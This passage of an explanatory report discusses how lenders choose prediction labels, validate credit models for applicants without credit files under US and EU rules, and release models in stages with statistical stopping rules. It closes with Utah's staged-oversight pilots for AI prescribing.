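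*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reports an improvement in wellbeing of 0.281 standard deviations, mostly from less depression. About 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. The benefits seemed greatest for people who were unemployed or had low credit scores, although these differences were not statistically significant. If the differences are real, the people who would gain most are among those a model that predicts default is most likely to reject.

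The researchers invited all 46,937 applicants in the trial to take the survey, but their main analysis includes only 1,618. They weighted the responses to correct for some differences between the groups. But the results would look too favorable if people who had a bad experience with their loan were less willing to respond.

In South Africa, people's finances improved but their mental health may have worsened, while in Nigeria their mental health improved without a noticeable change in their finances. The loans and follow-up periods differed, so these results don't contradict each other. But a lender that wants to predict "benefit" has to decide which kind of benefit it means.

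In a larger Kenyan study, *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) also reported economic gains. They used data from a digital lender that randomly approved some applicants its model would have rejected, and compared 5,023 of these borrowers with 4,352 people who had been refused. The borrowers later reported monthly incomes 20.8% higher and were 23.5% more likely to have work. According to phone records, they also traveled to more cities.

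The lender recorded most of these outcomes only when someone applied for another loan, which creates a selective labels problem even though the original approvals were random. Borrowers whose loans had left them in serious trouble may never have applied again. Chen and colleagues matched borrowers with refused applicants by credit score and application date, and found similar results for some measures in data that the lender's app collected automatically. But those data omitted people who had uninstalled the app.

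Other researchers have compared people just above and just below a lender's cut-off score. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks*, borrowers in Kenya coped better with financial shocks and spent more on education, but households did not save more or own more productive assets. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2022) found no harm to borrowers' financial wellbeing in Malawi, although most paid late and incurred high fees.

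Innovations for Poverty Action's review of this evidence, *The Promise and Harms of Digital Credit*, concludes that the average borrower did not gain economically but felt modestly better off. The causal studies did not find harm, but descriptive studies found more debt stress, overcharging and abusive debt collection. An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to some borrowers.

Efforts to increase repayment can also have different effects on borrowers' welfare. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, an Innovations for Poverty Action study of overdue digital loans, found that even basic reminders substantially increased repayment. Reminders about eligibility had little effect on behavior but made borrowers worse off, a harm that a lender measuring only repayment would have missed.

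### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that the choice of label is one of several problems that recur whenever institutions use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them. They call this practice predictive optimization. They examined eight systems, including tools for pretrial release, hiring, lending, child protection and medical care, and looked for seven flaws:

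- An accurate prediction may not show what to do. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move, and extra tutoring won't change that.
- The recorded outcome may differ from the intended one.
- The people in the training data may differ from those the system is used on.
- Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method.
- Accuracy may differ between groups in ways that changing the algorithm can't fix.
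- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision, and providing one may cancel out the savings from automation.
- People may change their behavior to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless their developers can justify them. They argue that critics currently usually have to prove harm after a system is in use.

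The evidence is uneven. All seven findings for a life insurance model, and six of the seven for Upstart, rest on partial evidence, which can include evidence from similar systems. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. Their survey is good evidence that these questions are worth asking about any new system, but it doesn't measure how much harm each flaw causes.

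*Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)* is the psychologist Michael Inzlicht's reply to a related book by two of the same researchers. He argues that people should compare algorithms with the human decisions they replace, which are also biased, inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Researchers found and largely corrected the bias in the health-care algorithm, but Inzlicht doubts they could have done the same for thousands of individual doctors.

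This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, and Wang and colleagues agree that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. But human intuition is not the only alternative. One of Inzlicht's main examples is a points system for graduate admissions, in which staff choose the criteria and weights. Wang and colleagues would not call that predictive optimization, because people decide what matters, rather than a model trained on one outcome. They also suggest lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard, but Inzlicht objects that lotteries ignore real differences between people.

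A fair comparison must also consider which people the algorithm would replace. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) compares each doctor's error rates with the algorithm's, accounts for chance, and recommends replacing only some doctors. Combining human judgment with an algorithm may work better than choosing one. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found that human judgment could add substantial predictive value even where several models agreed.

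All these comparisons depend on the label. A loan officer who rejects the shop assistant because of the unpaid rent will look worse than a model if the test counts only defaults. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that when people make decisions with machines, they can shift their attention from moral questions to what the machine measures. A lender needs to decide what the loan officer and the model are both supposed to achieve before comparing them.

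### Finding out what people want

A lender can begin by asking the people its decisions will affect, including those who have never applied. For example, if it wants to lend to market traders without credit files, it could describe 20 realistic loans to 50 traders and ask whether it should have made each one, and why. The experiment on facts and judgments suggests asking this question directly as well as collecting facts about hardship. It also suggests getting several opinions on each case, because an average can hide disagreement.

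Interviews have limits, especially interviews about debt. In South Africa, half of the survey respondents known to have borrowed from the lender in the previous year did not report any borrowing. Karlan and Zinman think the most likely reason is embarrassment. In Nigeria, 94% of those surveyed said they did not regret borrowing from the lender, but that does not show whether the loans improved their finances.

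The lender should also write down how costly each kind of mistake is before it sees the model's results. Otherwise, it could choose the costs that make its preferred model look best. If c is again the cost of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong approval, the lender should approve applicants whose default risk is below

c / (1 + c)

A lender that earns $50 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default has a c of 0.125, so it would approve people whose risk of default is below 11%. If the traders consider a wrongful refusal half as bad as a default, c is 0.5 and the limit is 33%. For applicants between 11% and 33%, the right decision depends on whether to use the lender's c or the traders', and improving the model's accuracy can't settle that.

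The lender can then test whether the choice of label affects its decisions. Suppose it trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict repayment without missed rent, and each approves 500 of the same 1,000 applicants. If both models approve 440 of the same people, their decisions differ for 120 applicants, with 60 approved only by the first model and 60 only by the second. The lender could show those 120 cases to a panel of traders. If the decisions differed for only four people, the choice of label would hardly matter for this group, although both labels could still miss something important.

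Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the intended outcome for a small group even if there are too few cases to train a model. For people with no credit file, the lender could interview some new borrowers about missed rent and other hardship. To measure benefit, it would also need to choose borrowers at random from a larger group of applicants and interview the rest too. With 200 people in each group and an employment rate of about 80%, the margin of error for the difference in employment would be about 8 percentage points. A sample of this size could detect an effect as large as the 11 points found in South Africa, but it could easily miss a smaller benefit or harm.

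## Validation rules and staged release

A lender that wants to use a model on people without credit files has to decide when its evidence is good enough to start. Regulators have written rules that bear on this decision, but mostly for lenders that can soon compare predictions with outcomes. A lender that can't do so yet can limit how much depends on the model while it waits for repayment records.

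### US guidance for banks

From 2011, the main US text on checking bank models was a guidance letter, SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, three bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It isn't enforceable, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, mentions plans to ask banks for information about their use of AI.

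Under the guidance, validation normally comes before a model's first use and includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. If a bank needs the model sooner, the regulators recommend explaining its limitations to the people concerned and adding controls, such as limits on its use. They also recommend considering extra analysis when a bank extends a model to a new purpose. Applying a model built on existing borrowers to people without credit files would be such an extension.

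The 2011 guidance, as published by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024), dealt more directly with missing outcomes. In it, regulators told banks that could not validate a model because of "data paucity" to document the problem, report it to senior management and compensate with other controls. They also warned that a close match between a model and a benchmark could give a bank a "false degree of comfort". The Malaysian credit score described earlier is an example, because its developers took comfort from its agreement with a firm's past refusals.

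The most specific advice came from the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), which the regulator also withdrew in April 2026. The document accepted that banks entering a new market often use an existing scorecard temporarily. It called this a "second-best approach" and said they should check, before launch or within about three months, whether the scorecard suited the new applicants. Three months is enough time to compare applicants' features, but the OCC noted that their creditworthiness might not become apparent for 18 to 24 months.

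The OCC also explained how a scorecard can appear to work while losses rise. In its example, accounts with a score of 200 used to include 60 good ones for every bad one and now include only 30, so their default rate has doubled from 1.6% to 3.2%. If the same happens at every score, the scorecard still ranks borrowers correctly, and its developer may still call it valid.

Losses can exceed expectations even if every risk estimate is right. Suppose a lender invites 1,000 people without credit files to apply, half with a 5% risk of default and half with a 15% risk. It expects equal numbers of each to accept, which would give a default rate of 10%. If 100 of the safer people and 300 of the riskier ones accept, the default rate will be 12.5%. The OCC observed this pattern in banks' marketing campaigns. To detect it without waiting for defaults, a lender can compare the scores of the people who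 accept with the scores it expected.

### US lending law

The Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 202*, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. The regulation defines a statistically sound scoring system as one based on a comparison of creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from the recent past. A lender with too little credit experience to validate a system on its own borrowers must do so once it has enough. If the system fails, it no longer counts as statistically sound. Lenders can still use unvalidated systems, but only a validated one may score an applicant's age, according to Federal Reserve testimony (2010).

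This definition assumes that a lender can tell which past applicants were creditworthy, but the lender knows this only for those it approved. The definition also sets no number of loans or deadline for "sufficient" experience, so a lender could postpone the test for years if it made very few loans to people without credit files.

A lender that refuses an applicant must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that failing to reach a qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be the main factors the lender actually scored. One accepted method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. If those averages were 40 points for credit history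 and 30 for income, and the applicant got 10 and 25, credit history is the main reason.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It must disclose "age of automobile", for example, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. An accurate reason therefore describes the model but isn't evidence that the model is right. A lender could truthfully tell someone that it refused them for having no credit history, even if it had no evidence about how such people repay.

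Until recently, Regulation B also had an "effects test" for disparate impact, under which a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a rule issued on April 22, 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Intentional discrimination remains illegal. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the change took effect on July 21 and that fair-housing groups and two analytics companies have challenged it in court. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027.

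Under the old test, described in the OCC's 1997 guidance, a scoring factor was justified if it was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable link to creditworthiness. A lender could usually show the statistical relationship only among people it had approved, because it had no loan outcomes for the others. Statistical tests for a fairer alternative have the same problem.

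The 2026 rule also stops lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies for special-purpose credit programs. This removes one way of collecting repayment records for groups that lenders have rarely served. A program for people without credit files would not need to use any of those characteristics.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and developers must state that level in the instructions for use.

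None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. An amendment postponed their start from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) in The National Law Review.

A dataset that includes refused applicants can represent their features but not their outcomes. Liu and colleagues warn that an assessment of "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 may be wrong if it uses only observed outcomes, and that the required documentation may leave out the cases that matter most for policy.

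A validator can still give regulators useful evidence, provided it is clear about what each piece supports.

| What the lender needs to show | Evidence it can offer now | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| The data suit the new population | A comparison of new applicants' features with those of past borrowers, including how many have no close match | Whether similar people repay at similar rates |
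| The model is accurate | Results for existing borrowers, labeled as such, and bounds for everyone else | The bad rate among new borrowers |
| The model works as designed | Paired applications and tests of the direction of its scores | Whether its risk estimates are too high or too low |
| The remaining risk is under control | Limits on lending, a stopping rule and a date for the next review | How large the losses will be within those limits |

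For people unlike anyone the lender has approved, it should report the bounds of 0% and 100%, not the model's AUC among existing borrowers.

### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets a lender collect outcomes while limiting its losses. It could work as follows:

1. **Run the model without acting on it.** The model scores real applications, but staff decide as before. This can reveal missing data, software faults and unexpected scores. It produces no repayment records for people whom staff would refuse anyway.
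2. **Make small loans.** The lender approves some new applicants for $50 and offers more to those who repay.
3. **Limit each batch.** The lender makes 100 loans and then checks the results against limits it wrote down before launch. With $50 loans, it can lose at most $5,000 in principal per batch.
4. **Watch for early warnings.** These include a change in the mix of applicants and missed first payments.
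5. **Reduce human review gradually.** Staff approve every loan at first, later review decisions after the fact, and eventually check a random sample.

Offering larger loans to borrowers who repay creates a new selective labels problem. Suppose 100 people borrow $50 and 20 default. The other 80 borrow $100 and 8 default, and the remaining 72 borrow $200 and 9 default. The default rate on $200 loans is 12.5%, but it covers only people who had already repaid twice. If the lender wants to offer $200 to newcomers, it needs to test this on a small random sample of them.

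Human review can also distort the results. Suppose the model approves 100 people, staff veto 20 of them, and 8 of the other 80 default. The 10% bad rate reflects the decisions of both the model and the staff. If 10 of the 20 vetoed applicants would have defaulted, the model alone would have had a bad rate of 18%. The lender would discover this only after it reduced the review, unless it had approved a random share of the vetoed applicants.

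### A stopping rule for batches of 100 loans

Suppose the lender will tolerate a bad rate of 15% among its new borrowers. If the true rate is exactly 15%, a batch of 100 loans will have 15 defaults on average, but chance alone will often produce more. A rule to pause at 16 defaults would stop lending 43% of the time. If the lender instead pauses at 21 or more, the chance of a false alarm is

sum from k = 21 to 100 of C(100, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(100 − k) = 6.6%

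where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers from 100. The table compares this rule with a more lenient one.

| True bad rate | Chance of pausing at 21 or more defaults | Chance of pausing at 23 or more defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 15% | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 44% | 26% |
| 25% | 85% | 71% |
| 30% | 98% | 95% |

The rule usually catches a default rate of 25% or more but misses a rate of 20% more than half the time, so a batch that passes is weak evidence that the rate is below 15%. The lender can improve on this by also checking the running total of defaults. If it pauses at 90 or more defaults in 500 loans, it has an 88% chance of catching a 20% rate and about a 4% chance of a false alarm at 15%.

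If the true default rate is 15%, the 21-default rule has about a 50% chance of causing at least one unnecessary pause in ten batches, so a pause should lead to an investigation, not automatically end the program. The calculation assumes that borrowers default independently. If a flood closes the market where many of them trade, a batch could exceed the limit even though the model usually works well.

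The larger problem is that results come late. Suppose the lender makes 100 loans a month and defines default as missing three monthly payments in a row within a year. No loan can default in the first few months, and by the time the first batch has a full year of results, the lender will have made 1,200 loans. If the true bad rate is 25%, about 300 of those loans will default, 120 more than the lender was willing to tolerate. The lender can pause as soon as a batch has its 21st default, but that may be only a month or two before the year ends.

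If the lender waited for each batch to finish before starting the next, ten batches would take ten years. A compromise is to cap the number of loans with unknown outcomes at, say, 300. The lender also needs to compare batches at the same age. If it has made 600 loans in six months and 20 have defaulted, a bad rate of 3.3% would be misleading, because most of the loans are too new to have defaulted.

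Missed first payments give an earlier but weaker signal. If 40% of defaulters and 3% of repayers among existing borrowers missed their first payment, a batch with a 15% bad rate would have about 9 missed first payments, and one with a 25% bad rate would have about 12. If the lender pauses at 14 or more, the false-alarm rate is about 5%, but this rule detects a 25% bad rate only a third of the time, compared with 85% for the full-year rule. The 2011 bank guidance recommended such early-warning measures only as a complement to later outcomes.

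The signal may also mean something different for new borrowers. A market trader with irregular income might miss the first payment and catch up a week later. The lender can find out only by following its first batches to the end.

### Utah's AI prescription pilots

A recent medical example of staged release is a pilot that Utah approved in October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from a mistake, much as a small loan does.

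Utah's contract with the company relaxes certain rules for 12 months, but the state has not certified that the AI works. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) states that relaxing the rules is not an endorsement.

Physician review can catch errors such as an unsuitable drug or an overlooked allergy. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of errors they would notice is probably below 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits apply to patients like the first 500, who may differ from those who sign up later.

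Agreement between the AI and the physician does not show that patients' skin improved. If a photograph makes another condition look like acne, both may get it wrong. Seeing the AI's choice first may also influence physicians, as the risk score influenced the judge in the Wisconsin bail trial. Nolla could test for this by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's recommendation.

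A high agreement rate can also hide the most important mistakes. Utah approved an earlier pilot in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Deseret News (2026) reports the company's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. If physicians would refuse 10 of 1,000 renewal requests, a program that renewed everything would also agree with them 99% of the time, but it would miss all 10 refusals. Doctronic's figure may come from harder decisions, but a regulator would need to see the agreement rate for refusals separately.

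Random sampling can also miss rare errors. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review Doctronic's first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% at random. If 10 of the next 1,000 renewals are unsafe, the sample has a 35% chance of including none of them.

The Washington Examiner's *Utah allows AI to renew medical prescriptions* reports that the state also plans to judge the Doctronic pilot by whether patients get and take their medicine on time, and by safety, satisfaction and cost. These measures reflect what patients want much more closely than agreement does. Nolla could similarly ask patients for new photographs after a few months and compare their progress with that of patients treated by physicians.

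Physician agreement is still better evidence than a loan officer's agreement would be for people without credit files. Physicians have seen the results of the same treatments in many earlier acne patients, so their judgment reflects real outcomes. A loan officer whose employer has always refused people without credit files has never seen how they repay.
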